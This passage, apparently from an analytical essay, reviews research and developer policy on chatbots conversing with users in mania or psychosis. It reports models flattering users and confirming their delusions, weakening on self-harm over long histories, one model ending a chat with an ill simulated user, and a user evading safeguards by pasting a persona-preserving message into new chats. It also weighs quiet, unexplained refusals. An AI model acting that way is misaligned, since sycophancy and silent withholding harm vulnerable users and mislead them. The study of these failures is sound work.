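How the participants were selected is a bigger problem than the coding. Everyone in the study, or someone close to them, believed that a chatbot had harmed them, and the researchers left out logs that showed no delusions. We have no diagnoses for the participants. The study also has no comparison group of people who talked to a chatbot for as many hours and came to no harm, so we can't tell how much of this flattery an ordinary user receives. Most of the conversations whose model is known were with GPT-4o,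 which OpenAI has since retired. The study describes how these conversations went wrong, but we can't use it to estimate the chance that Owen's will too.

### Who influences whom?

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used logs from nineteen people recruited in the same way to test the loop itself. They asked whether a delusional message from one side makes a delusional message from the other more likely later on. Their statistical model has roughly this form:

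log-odds that the next message endorses a delusion = baseline + *a* × (the chatbot's recent delusional messages) + *b* × (the user's recent delusional messages)

An earlier message's influence fades with every turn, and the researchers estimated both how strong that influence is and how fast it fades. They fitted separate versions of the model for users and chatbots, which gives four paths of influence.

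The model predicted users' messages much less accurately when it left out chatbots' influence on users, which suggests that chatbots do more than echo people who were already deluded. Users had a strong effect on chatbots, but half of it was gone in about half a turn. Chatbots' effect on users was weaker at first but lasted longer.

Of the four paths, the strongest ran from the chatbot's earlier messages to its later ones. On average, this path roughly tripled the odds that a chatbot's next message would endorse a delusion, while each of the other three raised the odds by a quarter to a half. On this account, a delusional conversation keeps going mainly because the chatbot stays consistent with what it has already said. The assistant's early remark that Owen's idea was remarkable would then matter more than how agreeable the assistant is tonight.

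These patterns over time don't prove cause. If Owen gets more manic from one night to the next, his messages and the chatbot's replies could both grow stranger without either making the other worse. Staying on a topic could also look like influence, since two parties who spend an hour on earthquake prediction will both keep saying implausible things about earthquakes. Mehta and colleagues say that the best test would be an experiment that varied the chatbot's behaviour, but that it would be unethical to induce delusional episodes to run one.

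### Does a long history make an assistant worse?

Researchers can safely experiment on the assistant's half of the loop. Nicholls and colleagues compared five models' replies using the same conversation history. A researcher created the history by playing Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation, in a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5 Instant. Each model received test messages after none of this history, the first 50 turns, or all of it. In these messages Lee proposed, for example, to stop his medication, hide his beliefs from his psychiatrist or cut off his family. Human raters, who did not know which model had written each reply, scored the 195 replies used in the numerical analysis from 0 to 3 for risky behaviour and for safe behaviour.

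The history made some models riskier and others safer. GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 and then 2.12, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 0.90 to 2.08. Grok 4.1 Fast already scored 1.65 with no history. But GPT-5.2 Instant's score fell from 0.33 to 0.04 after 50 turns, and Claude Opus 4.5 also intervened more once it had some history. The safer models treated the earlier conversation as evidence that Lee was unwell, while the others kept replying as if his story were true.

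Gemini 3 Pro often gave Lee protective advice without questioning his story. For example, it urged him to keep taking his mood stabilisers to protect his ability to record glitches in the simulation. An assistant could do the same with Owen by telling him that such an important formula needs an inventor with a steady salary. He might keep his job, but he would be more certain of the formula, and the advice would no longer persuade him once he decided that the formula required full-time work.

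*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 589 stretches of real conversation from 18 people who had experienced delusions. The models answered the users' messages in place of the original chatbot. All of them did better than the original replies on delusional content, partly because the researchers had picked the stretches for their bad replies. GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming sentience, in 15.6% of its scored replies, compared with 86.2% in the original transcripts. But longer histories made the results worse. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm in reply to suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

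The two results may be compatible. Nicholls and colleagues started with no history, and a single strange message gives a model little to judge by. Moore and colleagues started with stretches of up to twenty messages and then added hundreds more. Perhaps a moderate amount of history helps a good model see that someone is unwell, but the benefit fades when the history gets very long. Claude Opus 4.5's safety scores fit this pattern, rising from 1.96 to 2.79 after 50 turns and falling to 2.47 after 116, though with only one reply to each message, the drop could easily be chance. Owen's nine days of conversation are much closer to the very long histories.

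Neither experiment shows whether a correction lasts. Nicholls and colleagues scored one reply at a time. In *DelusionEval*, each test returns to the original transcript, so a model never has to maintain the correction it has just made. Owen would argue with a correction, and the context window would still contain nine days of praise.

### When distress comes inside a delusion

An assistant might recognise that a user is in trouble and still fail to help. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani et al., 2026) simulated 4,200 conversations between six models and 30 invented users based on 40 reported cases. Each conversation came in two versions. In both, the user became equally distressed and mentioned harming themselves or someone else in the last four of sixteen turns, but in one version the distress was connected to a delusion. A user in that version might say, for instance, that hurting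 themselves served a spiritual purpose.

The small open model OLMo-3-7B directed the user to professional or social support at least once during those last turns in 66% of conversations in the version without a delusion, and in 22% in the version with one. Qwen3-30B's rate fell from 37% to 11%. Yet when the researchers asked the models to assess the user's distress before replying, the models recognised it at similar rates in both versions. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 instead offered more help when there was a delusion.

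A run of replies that comforted the user was associated with fewer offers of help, whether or not there was a delusion. A run that accepted the user's premises was associated with slightly more offers of help in ordinary distress, but far fewer when the premises were delusional. Aquilina and colleagues suggest that each unchallenged premise makes a later challenge harder. Telling the weaker models to check for distress did not stop them from confirming delusions. Telling them to check for delusions and plan a reply accordingly helped, though some were poor at detecting them.

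All of these users were simulated, and none of their delusions was a manic business plan or a scientific discovery like Owen's. Still, the findings are similar to those from the chat logs. Most of the evidence of harm concerns assistants that go on agreeing, and there is much less evidence about assistants that keep talking but disagree.

### What could go wrong if the assistant stops?

Every user in the chat-log study expressed friendship or love for the chatbot. If the assistant abruptly ends a relationship like that, Owen loses his partner and may still believe in the formula. Nicholls and colleagues warn that a user in this position may feel abandoned or deceived, and may have nobody to discuss the beliefs the model helped him form. Owen may also turn to a more obliging model, which he could find in about a minute.

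Losing a chatbot can become part of a user's delusion. Fear that "their" chatbot would be erased was a constant theme in the logs, and the researchers thought it fed delusions about AI companies. One user believed that a company had killed his AI girlfriend, and wrote about killing people who worked there. Developers therefore can't assume that a user will see the end of a conversation as a safety measure, though this case doesn't show that ending conversations tends to make people violent.

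Stopping also gives up any influence the assistant has. In psychotherapy, the strength of the bond between therapist and patient is among the most reliable predictors of a good result. Nicholls and colleagues think a similar bond might make someone more willing to accept a challenge from a chatbot. Claude Opus 4.5 used this bond when it broke off the shared story, admitted its own part in building it, and told Lee that it was not abandoning him. Nicholls and colleagues found this the most credible way to correct course late in a conversation, but they did not test it with real users. They also acknowledge that so much warmth could deepen the dependence it is meant to reduce.

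A dismissive reply can also do harm, because someone who feels brushed off may leave before taking in the advice. Aquilina and colleagues rated Claude Haiku 4.5 more dismissive of users' feelings than GPT-5.5, although both were very safe by their other measures.

### Should an assistant be able to hang up?

James O'Donnell argued in MIT Technology Review in October 2025 that AI companies should let their chatbots "hang up" on people whose conversations are harming them. The proposed loop gives his argument considerable support, because it requires two parties and hanging up removes one. Hanging up works even when a model has been agreeing for so long that it can no longer produce a sensible correction. Owen might also sleep if he couldn't continue the conversation at four in the morning.

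OpenAI told O'Donnell that experts had advised it that continuing the dialogue may be better than cutting it off. This is OpenAI's summary of the advice, not a study, and the company has an interest in people continuing to talk. But the advice is plausible and fits the worry about abandonment.

Users can also easily get around a chatbot's ending the conversation. One user in the chat-log study had the chatbot write a message to preserve its personality despite the safeguards, then pasted it into one new conversation after another. Ending a conversation therefore interrupts the loop only if the user doesn't restart it elsewhere, and nobody has measured how often users restart it.

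*AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* reports that Adler recommends a middle course, nudging users to start a new chat. Owen would keep his assistant but lose the history. Based on the figures from Nicholls and colleagues, that should help if the assistant resembles GPT-4o, which was far less risky without the history, but it could do harm if the assistant resembles GPT-5.2 Instant, which detected the problem only with the history. A new chat would also do little for someone whose assistant remembers earlier conversations. The new chat could start with a plain note that the user has slept for six hours in three nights and that nobody has tested his formula. This idea is speculative, and a badly written note could carry the delusion over. When Aquilina and colleagues had weaker models summarise the conversation before replying, the models offered help less often.

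### Do reminders that it is only a machine help?

Reminding the user from time to time that he is talking to software is a gentler measure than stopping the conversation. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in 2026 that such reminders can hurt isolated people. Many users already know that a chatbot is not human, and someone who has no one else to talk to may feel lonelier when reminded. This is an argument about likely effects, not a trial result, but it is a fair objection to the idea that reminders are harmless.

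Reminding a user that the chatbot is an AI may also fail to address the problem. One participant in the chat-log study wrote to a chatbot "you're just an AI", then forgave it for possibly lying and said that a true friend wouldn't turn their back after one fight. This person already knew it was an AI and was still attached. Dohnány and colleagues cite an experiment in which people changed their answers to general knowledge questions more if they thought the chatbot was intelligent. Whether they thought it was conscious mattered less. Owen probably trusts the assistant because he thinks it is clever. Telling him that it is a machine would not change that, but he might trust it less if told that it praised his formula before anyone had checked it.

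A chatbot still shouldn't claim to have feelings. The chat-log study recommends that general-purpose chatbots not claim sentience or profess love, and a developer can follow that advice without making the assistant remind users every half hour that it isn't a person.

### The comparison nobody has made

No published trial compares continuing, redirecting and ending a conversation with people who are psychotic or manic. The experiments on conversation history measure what models write, not how it affects readers. The chat logs show what happened to people whose chatbots mostly agreed with them. Mehta and colleagues did not study what follows a refusal or a correction, though they mention research suggesting that flatly contradicting a delusion often fails. Anyone who says that ending the conversation would protect Owen, or devastate him, is reasoning from psychotherapy, a few cases, or common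 sense.

It would plainly be wrong to give some unwell users a flattering chatbot to see whether they got worse. A trial that compared honestly redirecting the conversation with honestly ending it would be easier to defend, because serious people recommend both responses and nobody knows which is better. Getting consent from people whose capacity is in doubt would still be hard.

Developers could learn something sooner by checking their existing records to see whether people whose conversations ended came straight back, what they said when they did, and how this compared with people whom the assistant had redirected. The chat-log study recommends that companies share anonymised data on harmful and borderline cases with independent researchers. Those data would not show what happened to people who never came back, since some will have gone to bed and others will have switched to another chatbot.

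## What do developers tell their assistants to do?

Developers had to choose a policy without that evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish much of theirs, and both tell their models to watch for mania and psychosis in users who have mentioned neither. They differ on how much the model may refuse such a user and how frankly it may explain itself. The published rules are aims, and OpenAI admits in its Model Spec that its models do not yet fully follow its own.

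### OpenAI's rule on delusions and mania

OpenAI's Model Spec gives every instruction a level of authority. Root rules come only from OpenAI, and developers and users can't override them. Below them are system, developer and user instructions, and then guidelines, which the model may drop when the context suggests that the user would prefer it to. To avoid being paternalistic, OpenAI puts as many instructions as it can at the lowest level, so a user can have ChatGPT talk like a pirate. But "Do not encourage self-harm, delusions, or mania" is a root rule, so ChatGPT shouldn't encourage a manic episode even if the user asks it to.

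OpenAI extended a section on self-harm to cover delusions and mania on 27 October 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). Under the extended section, the model should try to recognise signs of either condition, and should affirm what the user feels without affirming or escalating an ungrounded belief that might lead to distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day, reported 65–80% fewer replies that fell short of the company's desired behaviour. This figure measures compliance with OpenAI's standards, not whether users got better.

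OpenAI illustrates the rule with a user who believes that television newscasters can read his thoughts. In one version he only states the belief. In the approved reply, the assistant suggests that minds can find meaningful patterns in coincidences and asks whether the newscasters ever failed to mention what he was thinking, without bringing up illness or doctors. In the other version he is getting stressed and asks why the newscasters might be targeting him. The assistant declines to supply reasons, tells him that such experiences can be a symptom some people notice under stress, and suggests talking to a clinician or someone he trusts. It adds a crisis line in case he feels unsafe. OpenAI marks down the gentler reply in this version because it ignores his distress.

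Distress is a poor measure of how ill someone is, though it is a sensible reason to offer help, since an upset person has a motive to accept it. Believing that strangers can read your thoughts is a classic symptom of psychosis whether or not it upsets you, and people without insight are often in good spirits. In OpenAI's pair of examples, only the distressed user asks for help building up the delusion, so the pair gives no guidance on a cheerful user who makes the same request. Owen is much more like that cheerful user.

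### The sleepless user and the flight to Iceland

OpenAI's example of mania comes closer to Owen's case. A user says they feel incredible after two nights without sleep and are getting closer to universal truths. They say they need to see the Northern Lights to "connect the final dots", and ask for the cheapest direct flights to Iceland tomorrow. In the reply OpenAI approves, the model acknowledges the user's energy, notes that they haven't slept and that the decision may be impulsive, and recommends rest and a talk with a mental health professional or a loved one. It does not search for flights. In the reply OpenAI rejects, the model celebrates the user's energy and lists flights.

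Flying to Iceland is legal, and the assistant is overriding the user's choice on the thin evidence of a few sentences, though that evidence is stronger than its length suggests. Missing two nights' sleep is common, but most people feel terrible afterwards. Feeling wonderful is one of the more telling signs of mania, and this user mentioned it unprompted, whereas the assistant would have to ask Owen about it. The user's sense of approaching universal truths and wish to leave tomorrow also suggest mania.

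Wrongly refusing would also do less harm than wrongly helping. A user who is well would have to spend a minute on a travel site, while a manic user who gets the model's help could be alone in a foreign country the next night, with less money and still not sleeping.

OpenAI's procedure may favour the reply too. Under another root rule, the model should support people in navigating the world autonomously and not make decisions for them, which is a reason not to withhold the flights. When two root rules conflict, OpenAI wants the model to default to inaction, and not searching is a kind of inaction. That default makes sense where the danger comes from what the model might do, but less sense here, because doing nothing for a user who asked for help also affects the user.

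One objection to the reply is that nearly everything in the message has an innocent reading. Someone might be elated after a festival or after finishing a thesis. People do go to Iceland for the Northern Lights, sometimes at a day's notice, and "universal truths" may be a joke. Searching for flights also doesn't commit anyone to buying one, and seeing the price of a flight tomorrow can make someone reconsider.

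The model also asks the user nothing, so no answer could get them the flights, and this isn't the kind of pause Feinberg allowed. In its section on illicit requests, OpenAI goes further and tells the model never to ask about a user's intent in order to decide whether to comply. That is reasonable advice for dealing with criminals, who will lie, but a sleepless traveller has less reason to lie about whether this has happened before, and the answer would be useful.

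The model also doesn't tell the user that it is declining. It says nothing more about the flights, and a user in a hurry might assume that it missed the request. Although the model is open about its concern, the approved reply is closer to a quiet change of subject than to an open refusal. Elsewhere in the Spec, OpenAI tells the model to be explicit when it can't carry out an instruction.

OpenAI wants the model to be much slower to intervene in the kitchen. If a user on a live video call walks away from a lit stove, the model should stay silent until dark smoke rises from the pan. OpenAI accepts a small risk of fire to spare the user a needless warning, which is hard to reconcile with withholding a flight search because of one message. One difference is that the model can still warn the user when it sees smoke, whereas a user who has left for the airport may not come back to the chat.

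On balance, there is good support for the concern in the approved reply, but not for withholding the flight search without saying so. The model could voice the same worry, ask whether the user feels tired, and say openly that it would rather look up flights after the user has slept. Or it could give the prices, point out which fares are refundable, and say why it is worried. OpenAI's examples don't settle whether either reply would be acceptable, because the rejected reply combines the search with cheering. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar complaint about many examples in a later version of the spec, writing that their answers are too obvious to teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

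### May the model change the subject or leave?

In a separate section on mental health discussions, OpenAI tells the model that it "should never change or quit the conversation". In one reply it rejects, the model tells a suicidal user that it isn't comfortable with the topic and proposes another. OpenAI seems to have had in mind a model that backs away from someone who wants to talk about how they feel, whereas Owen wants to talk about anything else. The instruction, read narrowly, doesn't apply to him while the subject is earthquakes, but a broad reading would forbid the approved reply about Iceland, in which the model changes the subject from flights to sleep.

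Users and developers can also explicitly override the instruction, despite the word "never", because it has user-level authority. For example, a company that built a companion app on an OpenAI model could tell the model to end conversations that look manic.

The suggestion that users seek support appears in the same section, and Owen has already told the assistant that he doesn't want to hear about doctors. His instruction doesn't override the root rule, but that rule clearly requires only that the model not encourage his mania. It is uncertain whether the model must keep mentioning doctors, though OpenAI's approved replies to both the stressed user and the sleepless one mention a clinician or other professional.

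### What OpenAI changed in October 2026

OpenAI published a reorganised Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values well enough to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. One of the new version's five values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

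The passage most relevant to Owen, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, is about models that privately decide what someone "really" wants. OpenAI warns that such a model substitutes its judgment for the person's and risks "paternalism or worse". The model should still consider how the user might respond if they had more time to think or knew something they have overlooked, and it may raise these things. OpenAI's example is an angry email that a user might later regret sending. Mowshowitz sums up the position as warning people that they are being idiots and then letting them be idiots. Even if the model expects the user to change their mind later, it may not act as though they already have.

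This is close to Feinberg's view that a choice can be a person's own even if they later regret it. In the case of the forty seismologists, a model following the passage would tell Owen that he may see the announcement differently after a night's sleep, and then help him write it. The passage assumes, however, that a user who is given a good reason to reconsider is able to do so. Mania can weaken that ability, and a model that follows the passage faithfully would then help the user even though its sensible point had made no difference.

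The older rule on mania probably still stands. OpenAI's release note on the revision, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), mentions adjustments to some behavioural defaults and the removal of most style guidance, but lists no change to that rule. Still, the approved reply about Iceland is harder to reconcile with the new passage on paternalism than with the old Spec.

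Two smaller changes could affect someone like Owen. OpenAI added guidance on using memories and earlier conversations to understand what a person intends. A model with a record of Owen doing this every spring and then sleeping for two days would have good reason to be less cautious, but its memory could equally fill up with its own praise for the formula. OpenAI also moved its rule on side effects from root to user level, as Mowshowitz points out. That rule requires a model that can act in the world to minimise and disclose irreversible steps. If the assistant could send the forty emails itself, Owen could explicitly tell it to drop that caution, though the change may make little practical difference.

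### What Anthropic tells Claude

Anthropic steers Claude partly through a system prompt, which is text it places before the user's first message. It publishes the prompts for its own apps, including two recent ones, *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), dated 1 September, and *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), dated 9 November.

Both contain an instruction about people who are "unknowingly experiencing" symptoms such as mania or psychosis, meaning that they lack insight. Claude should avoid reinforcing their false beliefs, though it can validate their emotions. It should share its concerns openly, and can suggest a professional or someone the person trusts. If necessary, it can redirect the conversation. The instruction doesn't tell Claude to stop helping. In Owen's case, Claude would keep working on the formula, but would stop praising it and say that it was worried.

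Anthropic adds that Claude should not treat reasonable disagreement as detachment from reality. This protects users from the circular reasoning that critics of "lack of insight" object to. But Anthropic doesn't explain which disagreements are reasonable. Owen's claim that a formula with some misses can still be useful is reasonable, and a claim that every earthquake agency has falsified its records probably isn't, but most of what he types at four in the morning will fall between the two.

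Both prompts also tell Claude to assume that the person is a capable adult unless it suspects they are a minor, much as the Mental Capacity Act requires assessors to presume capacity. The instructions otherwise differ.

| Subject | Claude Fable 5.1 (September) | Claude Opus 5 (November) |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Don't diagnose, and don't name a condition the person hasn't disclosed | Don't diagnose, but Claude can suggest a doctor who could |
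| The person's mental state | Avoid making claims about it | No matching instruction in the wellbeing rules |
| Safety assessment questions | No instruction in the wellbeing rules | Avoid them if a crisis seems possible |
| Crisis or distress | No general order of priority | Put the person's wellbeing before the task as asked |
| Declining a request | No general threshold in the rules on refusals | Decline only if helping creates a concrete, specific risk of serious harm |

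The prompts belong to different models, so it isn't clear whether Anthropic changed its mind or thinks that the two models need different reminders.

The November threshold for declining would probably lead to a different answer about Iceland. A list of flights creates no concrete, specific risk of serious harm by itself, so Claude Opus 5 should presumably provide it and voice concern. Owen's resignation letter comes closer to the threshold because losing a salary is a concrete harm, but he would lose his job only if he sent the letter, and he may have savings.

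### Noticing a condition without naming it

Anthropic's instructions are awkward for Claude to follow. To apply the "unknowingly experiencing" rule, Claude has to form a suspicion about someone's mental state. Under the September prompt, it must then avoid making claims about that state or naming the suspected condition. The November prompt restricts its wording less but discourages some of the questions that could confirm or dispel the suspicion.

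Claude has good reasons not to name a condition. It can't examine users or, as the September prompt points out, verify what they tell it. Owen's sleepless week might have a cause other than mania. A wrong label could frighten him or, more likely, convince him that the assistant had stopped listening.

But the word "mania" is also useful. Owen or his sister could use it to look up the signs and tell a doctor what they suspected, whereas a vague expression of worry is easy to brush aside. Withholding the main concern also fits slightly oddly with sharing concerns openly. And if a fair test of Owen's capacity involves suggesting that he may be manic and asking what he thinks, Claude Fable 5.1 can't run that test unless Owen uses the word first. The prompt lets Claude discuss a label that the person has raised, so Owen would get a franker conversation if he snapped "I'm not manic" than if he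 said he felt great.

Claude can avoid most of this by describing what it has seen. It could tell Owen that he has reported sleeping about six hours in three nights and feeling better rather than worse, and that this combination is worth taking to a doctor before he resigns. This is specific without diagnosing him, and it gives him something he can dispute, which a chatbot's diagnosis doesn't really do.

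The advice against safety assessment questions is harder to interpret because Anthropic neither defines them nor gives a reason. Clinicians would normally take this to mean questions about whether someone plans to hurt themselves and has the means to do it. Claude may do better without them because, unlike a nurse, it can't stay with a patient who answers "yes". A run of such questions can also feel like an interrogation. If Anthropic means the same thing as clinicians, Claude may still ask Owen whether he feels tired or whether this has happened before, because neither question is about danger. A more cautious model might avoid those questions too, and would then have to act on less information. Anthropic also limits Claude Opus 5 to one question per reply, so it would have to spread anything like a capacity interview over several messages.

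Two other lines in both prompts fit mania badly. In ambiguous cases, Claude should try to make sure that the person is happy and approaching things in a healthy way. The happiness half of that test gives the wrong answer for Owen, who is very happy, and for anyone else whose illness feels good.

In the other line, Anthropic tells Claude to avoid recounting the conversation or auditing its own earlier behaviour when mental health concerns come up. Anthropic probably wants to prevent long apologies that shift the focus from the person to the model. But an assistant that has spent nine days praising a formula needs to withdraw that praise, which is hard to do without mentioning it. Nicholls and colleagues found this kind of admission the most credible late correction. A brief exception would be enough, such as letting Claude say in one sentence that it called the idea remarkable before anyone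 had tested it.

In long conversations, Anthropic can also add a reminder to a user's message to help Claude keep to its instructions. Users have complained about these reminders.

### What Claude's constitution adds

Claude's constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026, is a much longer document that underlies the prompts. It describes the character and values Anthropic wants the model to have. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's reliance on principles and rules of action.

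In the constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives, but also to give weight to their long-term flourishing and not only to what they want now. Anthropic considers it corrosive to flatter users or enable unhealthy patterns, and disrespectful to be paternalistic or moralise. When a legal activity would endanger only the person asking about it, Claude is told to weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally err on the side of autonomy.

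Resigning from a warehouse is legal and mostly endangers Owen, so the constitution's preference favours writing the letter. But that preference is only general, and it is most convincing for people who can weigh the danger themselves, such as a climber who knows the mountain. Anthropic also wants Claude to tell people when it declines to help, even if it doesn't say why, so that they can look for help elsewhere, and the approved reply about Iceland would not meet that standard.

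### Measures outside the model's instructions

Developers can also change which model responds. In October 2025, OpenAI described a router that detected sensitive parts of a conversation, such as signs of acute distress, and sent them to models that handled them better. At first these were slower reasoning models. After an update, the router used GPT-5 Instant if the user had selected a non-reasoning model or let ChatGPT choose. OpenAI has since retired GPT-5 Instant from ChatGPT.

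Rerouting restricts Owen less than ending the conversation would, since he can continue in the same chat. But OpenAI promised only that ChatGPT would say which model was active if the user asked, and Owen wouldn't think to ask unless he suspected a switch. A router that looks for acute distress could also miss someone who is euphoric. Anthropic reroutes some conversations too, but the prompt for Claude Opus 5 describes this as a safeguard against misuse in areas like cybersecurity, which is unrelated to the user's state of mind.

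Roth, in *ChatGPT will 'better detect' mental distress*, reported that OpenAI was adding "take a break" reminders that appear during long ChatGPT sessions. Because the reminders depend on the length of a session and require no judgment about the user, they are not overrides in the sense used here, and a well person has little reason to feel insulted by one. They are also weak. Owen has already dismissed better advice, and he can dismiss a reminder in a second.

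According to Releasebot, OpenAI also made GPT-6 less flattering on the day it published the new Spec. The change applied to people who use ChatGPT free, on the cheaper Go plan or without signing in. The main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans stayed the same. OpenAI's trusted contacts feature brings in another person, but only over self-harm.

Anthropic's tool for ending conversations is the most drastic of these measures. The company introduced it in August 2025 for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, mainly as part of its research on the possible welfare of AI models, and did not design it for people like Owen. Claude was to use it only when a user asked to end the chat, or in extreme cases of persistent abuse or harmful requests, after several attempts to redirect the user had failed. Users could immediately start a new conversation, or edit an earlier message and continue from there.

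Anthropic also told Claude not to use the tool when a user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or someone else. This suggests Anthropic thought an assistant should stay with a person in danger, which is roughly what OpenAI's experts advised. Yet in the experiment by Sterna and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.1 ended a conversation with a simulated user whose psychotic ideas were escalating. A tool built to protect the model from abuse can evidently also end a conversation with someone who is ill.

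## How often would an assistant misjudge a user, and how sure must it be to act?

To follow such rules, a model has to judge which users may be ill. Few users are manic or psychotic in any given week, so even a very accurate detector could flag more well people than ill ones. Arithmetic gives a rough idea of how many well people a detector would flag and how sure an assistant should be before it acts.

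### How many users show signs of illness?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. OpenAI called the analysis initial and warned that the numbers could change substantially as its methods improved.

The true share of ill users could be higher or lower. About one adult in a hundred has schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. Most of them are not in an acute episode in any given week, but some who are will only ask ChatGPT for a recipe, and no detector would notice them. The share could also be lower, because "possible signs" covers some people who are well.

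*Who's in Charge?* used Claude models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, and found severe "reality distortion potential" in 0.076% of them. The close match with the previous figure is largely a coincidence, because this one counts conversations, not people, and rates Claude's replies. A conversation counts as severe if Claude confirms a delusional belief or supplies fabricated information, so the figure would not include a manic user whom Claude answered sensibly.

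The same researchers found severe vulnerability in about one conversation in 300. Their definition includes "severely compromised capacity", which sounds closer to what an assistant needs to know about Owen, but it also covers other acute crises. The classifier's rating was within one severity level of the human rating more than 95% of the time. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a "moderate" rating counts as agreeing with a "severe" one. Nicholls and colleagues advise caution with both companies' figures because the definitions are broad and the detection methods differ.

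### A million users

Suppose the 0.07% figure is right, and a detector flags 90% of ill users (its sensitivity) and clears 99% of well ones (its specificity). The 90% and 99% are assumptions. Among a million users, 700 are ill, and the detector flags 630 of them and misses 70. It also flags 1% of the 999,300 well users, or 9,993 people. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged users who are ill, is 630 / (630 + 9,993), or about 6%.

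| Specificity | Ill users flagged | Well users flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 630 | 9,993 | 6% |
| 99.9% | 630 | 999 | 39% |
| 99.99% | 630 | 100 | 86% |

OpenAI makes the same point in a footnote. To detect a useful share of dangerous conversations, it has to accept some false positives, much as even a good test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000 may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

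If OpenAI's estimate of 0.07% is simply the share of users its detector flagged, the detector's specificity must be above about 99.9%, because a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of well users would have flagged at least 1% of everyone. Even then, the flagged users could be mostly ill or mostly well, and OpenAI does not say which.

It would be hard to prove that a detector is this specific, because someone has to decide which users are well. The clinicians who scored replies for OpenAI agreed on only 71–77% of them. They were judging replies, not users, and they would presumably agree more often about someone asking for a recipe. But a detector's mistakes will mostly involve people like Owen, about whom experts would disagree.

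Users who send more messages are more likely to be misjudged. If a detector with 99.9% specificity checks each message separately, and its errors are independent, a well person who sends 100 messages has about a 10% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once. After 500 messages, which Owen could easily have sent in nine days, the chance is 39%.

A user who shows signs of illness may also still be able to make the decision at hand. Suppose that half of the ill users the detector flags cannot. Then only about 3% of all flagged users are both ill and unable to decide, though a few of the others may be unable for another reason, such as being drunk. An assistant that refused a request from everyone it flagged would refuse more than thirty people for each one it had good reason to refuse.

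### How sure is sure enough?

Let *p* be the chance that the flag is right, *B* the benefit of a response to a user whom the assistant has rightly flagged, and *C* its cost to one whom it has wrongly flagged. Both are measured against carrying on as usual. On average, responding gains

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *C* / (*B* + *C*). If *p* is 6%, the cost of a mistake must be less than about one-sixteenth of the benefit of being right.

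The table applies this to the responses open to Owen's assistant. The ratios are guesses for illustration, since nobody has measured them.

| Response | Assumed benefit if right, for each unit of cost if wrong | *p* must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Continue, but stop affirming the belief | almost no cost | 0% |
| Voice concern once and continue | 20 | 5% |
| Decline one request | 4 | 20% |
| Redirect the topic openly | 2 | 33% |
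| Suggest a break | 10 | 9% |
| Pass the conversation to another model | 2 | 33% |
| End the conversation | 1, if it helps at all | 50% |
| Alert someone the user has not nominated | one-third | 75% |

The assistant should not praise anyone's untested formula, so it does not need a flag to stop. If Owen is well, voicing concern takes a few seconds of his time and irritates him somewhat. If he is manic, it might lead him to call his sister before he resigns. Repeating the concern takes more of his time and irritates him more. Declining to write the resignation letter does less good than it seems, because he can write it himself, though a delay at four in the morning may still matter.

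For ending the conversation, *B* may be negative, since losing the assistant could make an ill person worse. In that case, no value of *p* would justify it. Even if the assistant were certain that Owen is manic, it would still need evidence that ending conversations with manic people helps them. An alert cannot be undone, so it needs the most certainty, but it would harm him much less if he had nominated his sister to receive it while he was well.

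Even when the assistant is sure enough to refuse, it should choose a milder response, such as voicing concern, if that would bring most of the benefit. Each response also depends on a different probability. The assistant can voice concern if it thinks Owen may be ill, but soft paternalism allows it to refuse him for his own good only if his choice is not sufficiently voluntary, which is less likely than his being ill.

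One may object to the whole calculation because it uses a benefit to 630 people to justify wronging 9,993 others. This objection is weak for mild responses, since nobody has a right never to hear that someone is worried, but it is a good one for strong responses. A developer could meet it with a rule that the assistant should not override a serious choice unless this particular user is more likely than not to be unable to make it, however good the average result would be.

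### What a second sign adds

The assistant can update *p* as it learns more, with the same odds calculation used for Owen's denial that he is ill. The odds that a user is ill start at about 1 to 1,428. Ill users are 90 times as likely as well users to set off the detector (90% against 1%), so a detection raises the odds to about 1 to 16, a probability of about 6%.

Suppose the assistant asks a flagged user whether he feels tired, and ill users are ten times as likely as well ones to reply that they no longer need sleep. That reply would raise the odds that he is ill to 10 to 16, or a 39% chance. A third sign, five times as common among the ill, would raise the chance to 76%. If he instead follows the reply about sleep by explaining that he does this every spring before a conference, and well users are five times as likely to have such an explanation, the chance falls from 39% to 11%.

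These sums assume that the signs are independent, which they often aren't. A deadline can make a well person sleepless, excited and impatient, so an assistant that treated these as three separate signs would count the deadline three times. Flattery can have the same effect, and Owen's assistant has flattered him a lot. A report from his sister would be stronger evidence than another excited message because she can see things that neither the deadline nor the flattery explains.

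A starting probability of 0.07% is too low for Owen because he is not a random user. But he differs from one mostly in his sleeplessness and his grand project, and a detector would already have used both to flag him. The assistant cannot also use them to raise the starting probability, because that would count the same evidence twice.

### Too late or too soon

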